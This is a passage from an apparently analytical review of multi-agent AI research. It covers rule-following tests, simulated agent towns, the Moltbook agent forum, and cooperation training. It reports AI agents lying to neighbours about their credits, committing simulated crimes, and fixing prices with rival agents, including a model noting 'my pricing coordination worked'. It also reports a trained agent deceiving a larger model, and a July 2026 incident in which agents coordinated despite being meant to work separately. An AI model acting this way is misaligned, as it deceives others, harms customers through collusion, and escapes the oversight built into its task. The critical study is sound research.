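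The softer wordings come closer to measuring literalism. Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed every order, with or without the small fine, but followed the neutral statement only 60% of the time. It also complied far less often when the verb in the rule changed from "expects" to "recommends". A literal reader would treat a recommendation as optional, so Grok's answers fit literalism fairly well. Gemini's answers don't, because a literal reader would not stop obeying an order because it carried a small fine. Even for Grok the evidence is indirect, because buying from a certified supplier satisfied both the wording and the purpose of the order. The test can't show what Grok would do if the two conflicted, for example if the certified supplier were the one polluting the local river.

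The models rarely overlooked the rule. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation while recommending a supplier that broke it.

Information about other companies and pressure from colleagues could raise or lower the models' compliance. With the neutral wording and a small fine, Grok chose a certified supplier 8% of the time, and 92% of the time when told that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and by 28 in Grok, with no clear effect in the other models. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model. When an employee asked an agent to double-check its choice of an uncertified supplier, the agent often switched to a certified one. The reactions to other companies are conditional responses, which Okamoto and colleagues measured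 with one agent and a few added lines of text.

### Ten agents, fifteen days and one set of laws

Akkil and colleagues studied rule-following in a much richer setting, the five simulated towns of Emergence World. Each town had ten agents with the same names, roles and starting resources, and only the models behind them differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran all the agents in one town, and the fifth town used a mix of all four models.

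The agents could visit about 40 places and use more than 120 tools, including ones for talking, publishing, voting, punching someone, stealing and setting fire to a building. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also ask one another for credits.

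The laws consisted of a five-article constitution and bans on crime. The constitution required agents to vote, use their own judgement and back their claims with evidence, and agents could add articles if 70% of them agreed. The bans were in the descriptions of the tools for punching, stealing and arson, which called each act illegal or criminal. The main prompt repeated this for violence and theft.

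| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Votes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | a moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) | 183 | few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | none | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | the most votes, around 55% in favour | 15 |

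The crime figures are less exact than they look. The paper plots the towns' totals without printing the numbers, so the totals for the four homogeneous towns come from the project's web page. For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues give 352 crimes on that page, but the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237. An agent called Flora has 28 arsons in that breakdown and 56 elsewhere in the paper. The accounts of the votes differ too, since the web page and Fortune (2026) put approval in Grok's town between 55% and 85%. These discrepancies don't change which towns were violent and which were calm.

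GPT-5-mini's agents cast no votes, although the constitution made non-participation a breach of civic duty, so their town looks law-abiding only if crimes are all that is counted. They also failed to do what they needed to stay alive. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* that tests which check only an agent's output can't detect failures to act, such as a skipped security check. The tester may not have needed a group to find this failure, because a single GPT-5-mini agent, with scripted neighbours to vote on its grants, would probably have starved too.

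### What a single agent could have foretold

Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash took part in both studies. In the purchasing test, both always obeyed a plain order with no fine attached, so one might have expected their simulated towns to be peaceful.

The towns' laws, however, were less direct than plain orders. The prompt stated that violence "is criminal" but did not tell agents to refrain from it, and the same passage listed punching as a way to restore influence, one of the needs an agent had to keep up. It called stealing "not recommended" and warned of damaged relationships for agents that got caught. Grok and Gemini had been least likely to follow rules worded in similar ways, as neutral statements, recommendations or uncertain penalties. When Okamoto and colleagues combined the neutral statement with a small fine, both models chose a certified supplier only about 10% of the time. A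 tester who had matched the wording of the towns' laws would have had reason to expect trouble from both models. The comparison is loose, because buying toner from an uncertified supplier is very different from arson, and Okamoto and colleagues did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5-mini.

The towns diverged quickly. In Grok's town, an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back at once. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. In the same time, Claude's agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inaction and a requirement that public research claims be testable. A one-day run would have revealed most of the contrast between these two towns, though not the deaths. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers say the models were inclined to commit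 crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but the researchers' own logs suggest that much less time was enough.

### The town without crime

Claude's town had no crimes, no deaths and the most new laws. It also had the most confirmed lies.

Akkil and colleagues had a language model look for deception in every recorded action, then checked each suspicious case against the town's records. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, when it still had some. The researchers confirmed 18 such false claims in Claude's town, compared with 7 in the mixed town, 4 in Grok's and 3 in Gemini's. They set aside 11 more cases in Claude's town, in which agents spread false claims as part of declared experiments on how others would react.

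Claude's agents did deceive one another, but it's doubtful that they were the least honest, despite the ranking. A lie told to five neighbours counted as five cases, and all 29 suspicious cases in Claude's town came from about six episodes. Claude's agents also lived much longer than Grok's, and per day the two towns had about the same number of confirmed false claims, roughly 1.2 and 1. False claims about credits are also easy to check, whereas eight of the 16 suspicious cases in Gemini's town concerned stories that no record could confirm or refute.

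Claude's agents may have been following the law too literally, avoiding every crime on the list but telling lies the list didn't cover, and so missing the law's purpose. This explanation works only if the laws had no general ban on lying, since otherwise the agents broke a written law. The paper contradicts itself on this point. Its description of the set-up includes deception and hoarding among the prohibited acts. Elsewhere it defines the category that includes these lies as acts that break no explicit rule, and the prompts and constitution it prints contain no general ban on lying.

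If there was no ban, literalism is a possible explanation, but training is a strong alternative. Claude may avoid punching, stealing and arson because its training discourages them, whatever the town's laws are. Running Claude's town again without the laws, or with a law that permits punching, would help to decide between the two explanations. If the agents still hit nobody, the wording of the laws had little to do with the lack of violence. Akkil and colleagues did not run such a comparison.

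The voting record is also ambiguous. The prompt told agents to weigh each proposal and not simply vote for everything, and the constitution required independent judgement. Claude's agents voted diligently, but only about seven of their 332 votes were against. One could say they fulfilled the duty to vote but ignored its purpose. Agreeableness could explain the record, as could the tendency of copies of one model to answer the same question the same way. A few opponents may also have missed their chance to vote, because a proposal passed as soon as seven agents supported it. By contrast, Gizmodo reports that voters in Gemini's town rejected 27% of 26 proposals.

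The agents' roles sometimes conflicted with the laws, which makes literalism even harder to identify. Anchor's role was to create productive conflict, and the role description listed physical confrontation as one way to do so. In Claude's town, Anchor proposed the rule about testable claims and hit nobody. In Grok's town, Anchor punched Blackbox back with the words "punch the complacency out", which echo a line in the role description calling complacency the enemy. Both agents were following some of their written instructions closely. When a role and a law conflict, literalism doesn't determine which one an agent will follow, so the same trait could contribute to a calm town or a violent one.

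### Did norms spread in the mixed town?

The mixed town had three agents running Gemini, three running Grok, two running Claude and two running GPT-5-mini. For each model, Akkil and colleagues compared the share of actions that were violations in its own town with the share in the mixed town.

| Model | Violations in its own town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
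| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They call this pattern "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. On this reading, law-abiding neighbours made the Grok agents behave better, and lawless neighbours made the Claude agents behave worse.

Claude's increase comes from a single quarrel involving one agent, Kade. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. In Claude's own town, Kade had taken 1,826 actions without any. At the same rate, we would expect 1.3 violations there, with about a one-in-four chance of none. This calculation treats the violations as unrelated.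 Because all three belonged to one quarrel, a town without any would be even less surprising.

Nobody burned down Kade's home in the all-Claude town. In both towns, Claude may have been disposed to retaliate after severe and repeated attacks, and only the mixed town may have triggered that response. A norm would have spread only if living among lawbreakers changed how Kade reacts to the same provocation. Researchers could test this by taking Kade's memories from the ninth day in each town, adding the same account of a burned home to both, and comparing how the agent acts over many runs.

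Claude agents committed more violations in the mixed town, but their record on lying improved. None of their suspicious statements there was found to be deceptive, while ten of the town's twelve confirmed deceptions came from Gemini agents. If lawless neighbours had made Claude agents behave worse in general, one would expect more lies as well as more violations.

Grok's fall from 4.6% to 0.4% is far larger and harder to dismiss. Retaliation may account for part of it. In Grok's own town, violence spread through chains in which one agent hit another and the victim struck back. As an invented example, suppose that a Grok agent returns a punch 90% of the time and other models never do. Between two Grok agents, one first punch then leads to an average of ten punches in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). In the mixed town, only two of a Grok agent's nine neighbours also run on Grok. If it picks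 its target at random, a first punch leads to an average of three:

1 + (2/9) × 9 = 3

Violence per agent would fall by 70% even though every Grok agent had kept the same character. The real fall was about 90%, and the Gemini agents may well have hit back, so this can't be the full explanation. But it shows how much could change without any agent passing a norm to another. A tester could measure the tendency to retaliate by giving one Grok agent a log in which a neighbour punches it.

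Roles may explain some of the rest. In Grok's own town, the first fights involved Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed town, only Blackbox still ran on Grok, while Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini. The 4.6% figure averages over ten roles and the 0.4% figure over three. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8%, a spread that could come from their roles or from chance. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns. The model still mattered, because Kade, the risk researcher, broke the law in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in Grok's town, about 50 times the rate of the Claude version in the mixed town.

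Deaths also distort the crime figures. Crime in the mixed town rose steeply for 11 days and then levelled off. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the agents had begun to restrain one another, but on the web page they note that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Flora and Mira, both on Gemini, had committed 216 of the 237 violations in the breakdown by agent, so losing even one of them would have affected the total. Akkil and colleagues also report on the web page that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. This was probably in the mixed town, since no agents died in Gemini's town.

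The idea that norms spread is also unclear about whose norms spread. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's restraint to a "low-violation majority" and later describe the Claude agents as living among a "high-violation majority", but both phrases refer to the same ten agents. The first is right by number of agents, because eight of the ten rarely broke the law. If agents adopt the norms of most of their neighbours, Claude's agents should have had no reason to get worse.

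### Repeats and outside criticism

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found that the general character of each town stayed the same. This makes it unlikely that the calm in Claude's town or the collapse of Grok's was a fluke. They published figures from only one representative run per town, though, and reported that the numbers varied between runs. Small differences between the towns, such as Gemini's 5.3% and 4.2%, could therefore be due to chance. They present the results as illustrations of what the platform can measure and make no causal claims about the models.

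Akkil and colleagues also chose fairly cheap models because 15 days of constant activity is expensive, and the Grok version did not reason before acting. They have announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and a version of Grok that does reason. If Grok's town stays peaceful this time, the violence was a trait of one cheap model and is weak evidence about others from the same company.

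There has been little outside criticism. The newsletter AI Governance Lead praises the public replays and the attempt to vary only the model, but objects that the researchers designed the tools and incentives, that each town had only ten agents, and that chance affects the results. The objection about incentives seems the most serious. The researchers named violence in the prompt as a way to meet a need, gave each agent only three credits, and told one agent to manufacture conflict. Crime rates under these conditions may show how models differ, but not how often agents would commit crimes if they had less reason to.

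### Rules that serve no purpose

One line of theory gives a reason to value literalism, which can look like a defect because a sensible agent should understand what a rule is for. *READING THE ROOM* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2018 argument by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that "silly rules", such as dress codes and greeting rituals, can help keep a group stable even though they do nobody any direct good. Breaking a silly rule harms no one, so members can learn at little risk, from how others react, whether the group enforces its rules at all. This gives them some idea of what to expect when a serious rule is at stake. An agent that keeps to a pointless dress code might therefore do its group more good than one that follows only the rules whose purpose it can see.

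An agent can help in this way only if it knows which rules the group enforces. Wynn and colleagues call the ability to learn this from interaction alone *normative competence*. In their experiment, a newcomer joined two agents that were debating exam questions and following a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others replied only "No response", so the newcomer lost the benefit of their reasoning.

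Newcomers that could look back at their last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a Claude Sonnet model. They did much better when an extra step had a model compare examples and rewrite the newcomer's message to fit, though success still varied widely from rule to rule. In another version, the two agents also had habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a triangle symbol. Newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and kept doing so even when it put them at a disadvantage.

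An agent that copies everything hasn't identified the rule, so it isn't interpreting the rule either literally or by its purpose. If agents copy what their neighbours do more readily than they learn what their neighbours punish, anything that did spread in the mixed town may have been copied behaviour rather than a norm. Kade's reaction doesn't look like copying, though, since Flora was known for arson and Kade never burned anything.

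None of these studies varied literalism alone. The towns compared models that differ in many traits, and the purchasing test had no live group. Akkil and colleagues did not check whether Claude's agents obeyed the 32 articles they added, so it is unknown whether those laws helped the town.

To isolate the trait, researchers would need to run several towns on each of two versions of one model that differ only in how strictly they follow a rule's wording. The towns would also need laws whose wording sometimes defeats their purpose. For example, the law could forbid taking another agent's credits without consent, and an agent could die with credits that would save its starving neighbour. Because a dead agent can't consent, the stricter agents would let the neighbour starve. They might also steal less, because they would never talk themselves into an exception. Comparing deaths across the two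 sets of towns would show whether strictness saves more lives than it loses.

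## Moltbook: do large numbers of agents form a society?

The simulated towns had ten agents each, and researchers wrote their roles and first laws. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, is far larger, and nobody set it up as an experiment. It opened on 28 January 2026 and looks much like Reddit. Agents post in topical communities, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. Once the owner installs Moltbook's instructions, the agent visits the forum on a schedule, reads new posts and decides whether to write something.

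*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. By 31 January they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day in over 2,200 communities. Some wrote about their own consciousness, some announced a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and some declared humanity obsolete.

Security researchers then discovered that Moltbook had left its database open. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents it listed, an average of 88 each, and anyone could post as any agent. The forum shut down for repairs and reopened on 3 February. Meta bought it in March, and it is still running. Its homepage soon showed more than 2.8 million agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted only about 185,000 active ones. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) followed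 the forum for its first 40 days. By the end, 92.7% of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times had gone silent.

### Telling agents from their owners

Li tried to separate the posts that agents wrote on their own from those that people prompted. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, because it visits on a schedule, while a person can tell it to post at any moment. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the times between its posts divided by the average of those times. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

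Li then looked for the first post on each of six topics that had made the forum famous, and compared how common each topic was before and after the shutdown.

| Topic | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the topic's share of posts after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
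| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the six topics started with a clearly autonomous agent. Li attributes the first four to people and the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Li leaves open the origin of the secret-language topic, but The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people staged a viral post in which an agent appeared to call for a secret language.

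This is a good reason to distrust the famous posts, but the percentages are much less certain. Use of "my human" fell by a larger factor after the restart than three of the topics that Li attributes to people, so a fall like this can't show that people were the source. Irregular timing can't show it either. An agent that visits every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time would have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71, with no human involved. An agent that posted 20 times, exactly four hours apart except for one 44-hour gap during the shutdown, would score about 1.5 if the calculation included the gap.

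Other studies also cast doubt on the method. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites an analysis by Eziz that did not reliably find the four-hour rhythm in posting times. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the interval between visits as 30 minutes. They also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents. But these agents typically acted again within four minutes, which points to automation, and a script that posts in bursts also produces irregular timing.

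Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, and relied mainly on the shutdown to test it. Owners had to log their agents back in afterwards, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the authors were irregular, as expected. But Li also writes that scheduled agents resumed before people did, which contradicts this explanation.

Li also compared how threads changed as replies accumulated, using 267 threads in which at least one comment received a reply. When a human-influenced agent started the thread, the opening post averaged 119 words, comments 65, and replies to comments 16. When an autonomous agent started it, the averages were 67, 68 and 38. Li summarises the decline with half-lives (the number of reply levels over which a quantity halves) of 0.58 for threads started by human-influenced agents and 0.72 for those started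 by autonomous ones.

Li concludes that agents soon dilute whatever a person puts into a conversation. Word counts fall faster in human-seeded threads, but those threads also started with longer posts and so had further to fall. The half-lives also fit the averages poorly. With a half-life of 0.72, comments on a 67-word post should average about 26 words, but they averaged 68. Length is also a poor measure of whether ideas survive, since a 16-word reply can repeat a slogan in full.

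### What steering does to claims about character

Suppose a model never writes hostile manifestos on its own but will write one when its owner asks. One person with 88 agents could then fill a community with manifestos in an afternoon. The posts would show only that the model complies with such requests, which a tester could have learned by asking one agent. An observer who thought the posts came from 88 agents acting independently would wrongly conclude that the model is hostile and that its hostility spreads in groups.

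In Li's data, human-seeded threads also drew more comments than autonomous ones, with an average of 24 compared with 15. The posts that attracted the most attention were therefore especially likely to reflect what an owner wanted.

Even when nobody prompts an agent from day to day, its owner may have written its personality file, the part of its prompt that sets its tone and interests. A regular schedule doesn't show what that file contains. An autonomous agent's posts may therefore reflect its personality file, the model's default behaviour or a suggestion in Moltbook's instructions. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public posts alone aren't enough to determine how much came from people and how much from agents. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by putting their own agents on the forum. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used this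 approach with agents whose personality, model and rules were known.

### Testing the forum as a group

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether Moltbook's many agents could achieve together what one could not. They posted tasks at three levels of difficulty on Moltbook, using accounts that looked like ordinary agents, and did not guide the discussion afterwards.

The hardest tasks came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The middle level used school arithmetic, with the necessary facts spread over comments from several test accounts, so an agent had to read them all. At the easiest level, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one.

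| Task | Test posts | Posts that drew no comment | Results where agents did comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer to 4 of 35 questions |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the count |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of the exam questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. The forum's score was 0.19%, almost entirely because hardly any agents replied. On the 35 questions that did receive comments, the two models got five and seven right and the forum got four, a difference that could be due to chance. The arithmetic results suggest that agents could combine one another's information when they tried. They did worse at counting, and most of the failed replies were spam or off topic.

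These results count against the idea that group behaviour appears once there are enough agents. Larger groups were more predictable in the naming game, but there the program paired every agent with a partner and showed it the partner's choice. Moltbook has no such rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6% of posts received no comment. In 85.6% of the threads that had comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. The way an agent would respond to others has no effect if it never sees what they have done or never acts on it, so adding a million such agents produces many more posts but few exchanges.

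By contrast, the 1,200 or so OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident acted together, although they were meant to work separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) attribute this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their peers.

*Superminds Test* did not vary the number of agents, so it can't show that size never matters. The forum's feed may also explain some of the silence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 17% of posts with ten words or fewer drew any comment or upvote, compared with 85% of those with 500 or more, and that other agents mostly ignored accounts with no reputation score. A short counting exercise from a new account would probably get little response whatever it asked. With only 50 counting posts, the 70% that got no reply is not clearly different from the forum's usual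 60%, though the exam questions did far worse.

A single-agent test could help explain the silence. The tester would give one agent Moltbook's instructions and a feed containing the counting post, then record how often it replied. If it nearly always replied, the silence on the forum would mean that few agents saw the post. If it rarely replied, the tester could have predicted the silence without a forum.

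### Do the agents influence one another?

Several studies report signs that agents influence one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents posted more after receiving upvotes and that early hostility spread within threads. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that upvotes and comments barely changed what agents wrote next. Both findings can be true, since an agent may post more often without changing what it says. Neither study could rule out that owners saw the upvotes and told their agents to keep posting.

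*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw replies that warned against them or upheld a norm. Manik and Wang interpret this as early social regulation. But a model trained to be careful would probably object to the first risky instruction it saw, even if it had never interacted with other agents. Testing an isolated agent on the same posts would show how much of this behavior comes from its training.

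*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the largest later study, covering about 179,000 agents over 100 days. It represented each post's meaning as a list of numbers and used these to measure how similar the posts in a community were from week to week. Of 42 communities, 12 became significantly more uniform and eight significantly less so. The average difference in vocabulary between two communities also rose, from 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 means identical word use.

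Li, Han and colleagues found that the communities became distinct mainly because of who joined and who left. They saw little sign that members adapted to one another, which is part of how human communities develop local cultures. Agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks did not grow more alike. Newcomers' first posts already resembled their chosen community (a similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a random other community), and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks, compared with 3.4).

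Much of the newcomers' similarity may come from a shared topic, since a first post in a cryptocurrency community will usually be about cryptocurrency. The test for adaptation measures gradual change, which requires memory. Li, Han and colleagues describe agents that seem to have no lasting memory and to write each post from their prompt and the current thread. Such an agent could copy its neighbours' style completely every time it posts and still show no trend over 18 weeks. Owners also decide when to switch an agent off, so they may be responsible for some of the selection.

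*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that reply links show an association in conversation, not causal intent. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment on a human platform that avoided this problem by giving upvotes at random. A single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Giving random upvotes on Moltbook, and comparing what the agents who received them wrote next with what the others wrote, would measure influence much more directly than any of these studies.

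The best evidence of a common cause comes from six changes to Moltbook's instructions, which Zerhoudi and colleagues dated using archived copies. When Moltbook introduced a hard limit, such as a cap on how often agents could post, behaviour changed at once. Agents ignored the advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist they follow on each visit. This resembles rule literalism, although agents may also skip advice because it is in a file they rarely open. Thousands of agents can therefore change their behaviour together without influencing one another, because they all read the same file. Someone who saw only their posts could easily mistake the change for a new social norm, but a tester could predict it by giving one agent the old checklist and then the new one.

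## Training models on the reward of the whole group

In nearly every case so far, the developer had finished training the model before anyone put copies of it in a group. A developer who wants groups to behave well could instead train the model by rewarding it for what the whole group achieves.

### Whose reward counts

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. A common method compares several attempts at the same task. The *advantage* of attempt i is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

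Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average of the other rewards

If one of four attempts at a puzzle succeeds and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1/3. Training raises the probability of every word in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of every word in the failed ones.

When several agents are trained together, the developer has to decide whose reward to train each one on. Training each agent on its own reward treats the other agents as part of the task. Training every agent on the group's total reward gives each a reason to help the others, but doesn't show which agents earned the reward. Suppose three agents write a report that gets a high grade. One may have done all the work, another may have done nothing, and the third may have added an error that the first had to fix. A shared reward makes all three kinds of behaviour more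 likely.

Working out how much each agent contributed is called *credit assignment*. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that shared rewards can encourage agents to leave the work to others. It proposes comparing the group's result with the result when one agent is removed. This often helped pairs of agents solve mathematics problems, but the gains varied between models and sets of problems. But if either of two agents could have solved the problem alone, removing one doesn't change the result, so neither gets any credit.

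### How ordinary training made models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, began by training each agent on its own payoff. They used small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which played copies of themselves in three games for two players:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation earns 3 points each and mutual defection 1. The prompt called the two moves A and B, so that models would not simply recall the famous game.
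- **Splitting items.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls. Both know what each item is worth to each of them, and they state how many they want at the same time.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents send one message each, then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

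In Trust-and-Split, two honest agents that let whichever has the winning hand take all the coins earn 100 per round between them, or 50 each on average. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 to one agent and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

Every model ended at the greedy payoff in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them had started above it, so training removed existing cooperation. In the other two games, the Qwen models also earned more than the greedy payoff for a time, but the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to it. In Trust-and-Split, agents told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. A model that scores as cooperative on a single-agent test may therefore stop cooperating after further training, even if nobody intends to make it selfish.

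### Advantage Alignment

To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted *Advantage Alignment*, a method first developed for much smaller neural networks. Each agent still pursues its own payoff, but the method changes how much credit it gets for each move. It assumes that a partner tends to do what pays. An agent can therefore gain in the long run by making helpful acts profitable for its partner and harmful acts costly. Its credit for a move in round t is

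Cₜ = Aₜ + βγBₜ × Σ γ^(t−k) Aₖ, summed over the earlier rounds k

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the agent's own advantage from this round on, Aₜ.
2. Add up its advantages from earlier rounds. Because γ is below 1, recent rounds count more.
3. Find the partner's advantage from this round on, Bₜ.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3, scale the product by βγ, and add it to the agent's own advantage.

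As an invented example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose an agent gives up some coins, so that Aₜ = −1 and Bₜ = 2. If its advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the extra term is 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.24. The total credit is 2.24, so training makes the gift more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total credit is −4.24, so training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to give up coins after things have gone well for it and to keep them after things have gone badly.

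The method requires both agents' payoffs only during training. Piche and colleagues also repeated games with the same hands, so that a lucky deal did not look like a good move, and used earlier versions of the agent as about half of its opponents. Without those earlier versions, agents became greedy again in the item-splitting game.

The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for agents trained in three ways, all running on Qwen2.5-7B.

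| Trained on | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both agents' total payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the group's total reward earned the most when paired with each other, but they were also the easiest to exploit, because they had learned only with partners trained on the same reward. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less together but were better protected against exploitation. Their average of 41.6 includes two of eight training runs that produced greedy agents, which implies an average of about 46 for the other six. Results were similar in the item-splitting game, where pairs trained with Advantage Alignment earned 109.8 each, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. Against a greedy agent, agents trained with Advantage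 Alignment earned 82.0, while agents that always cooperated earned 68.3.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to exploit a fixed opponent. One agent played OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model running with little reasoning, and learned to claim that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Another played an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more reward. A tester could look for either opponent's reaction in a single agent by showing it a record of a partner that had lied or taken all the coins.

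It's unclear how far the method extends. It worked only with Qwen2.5 models, and all three runs with Olmo 3 7B broke down. The games had only two players, and returning like for like may work less well in large groups, as it did in the shared-resource games.

### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Cooperation in a market can harm outsiders, which was not possible in these games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warned that better cooperation may harm those left out of it and undermine useful competition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems "AI collusion".

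A developer who trains models on a group's total reward has to decide who belongs to the group. Suppose two agents sell an item that costs 4 to make, and 100 customers would each buy one for up to 10. If competition holds the price at 5, the sellers earn 100 in total. If both charge 10, they earn 600, and the customers are 500 worse off. Training on the sellers' total profit would count the extra 500 as a gain. If the total included the customers, their loss would cancel that gain.

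Agents can try to fix prices even when nobody has trained them on joint profit. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business, and that the model later noted "my pricing coordination worked".

A high price does not show whether sellers are enforcing it. In a cartel, a seller must expect that if it cuts its price, the others will respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to maximise its own profit against different rivals. To test for enforcement, they copied a running market, forced one agent to cut its price by 10% and observed how the other responded.

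| Rival during training | Price between two copies afterwards | Reaction to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Near the competitive price | None |
| Program that copied the agent's last price | Twice the cost, just above the monopoly price | None, so the cut paid |
| Program that often undercut the agent | Typically twice the cost | Matched in full, so the cut lost money in four of nine training runs |

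With either of the last two rivals, pairs could earn the same profits, about 1.5 times the competitive level. Only the agents that had faced the undercutting program enforced the high price, and they did so weakly enough that price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

These results complicate the case for Advantage Alignment. Returning like for like protected Piche and colleagues' agents from greedy partners, but the same kind of response kept customers' prices high in Tran and Yu's market. Training each agent on its own payoff ruined cooperation in the splitting games but lowered prices in the market. Whether a trait such as reciprocity is desirable therefore depends on who else it affects. Piche and colleagues did not put their agents in a market or measure harm to outsiders. Tran and Yu measured prices and profits, which indicate that customers paid more, but did not train any agents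 on joint profit.

In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had begun colluding for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when they were told it had stopped. When the reward continued and a new agent replaced one of the colluders, collusion formed again, even if the new agent ran on a different model. The habit was in the agents' memories, so a tester would not find it in a fresh copy of either model.

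### One reward for a whole organisation

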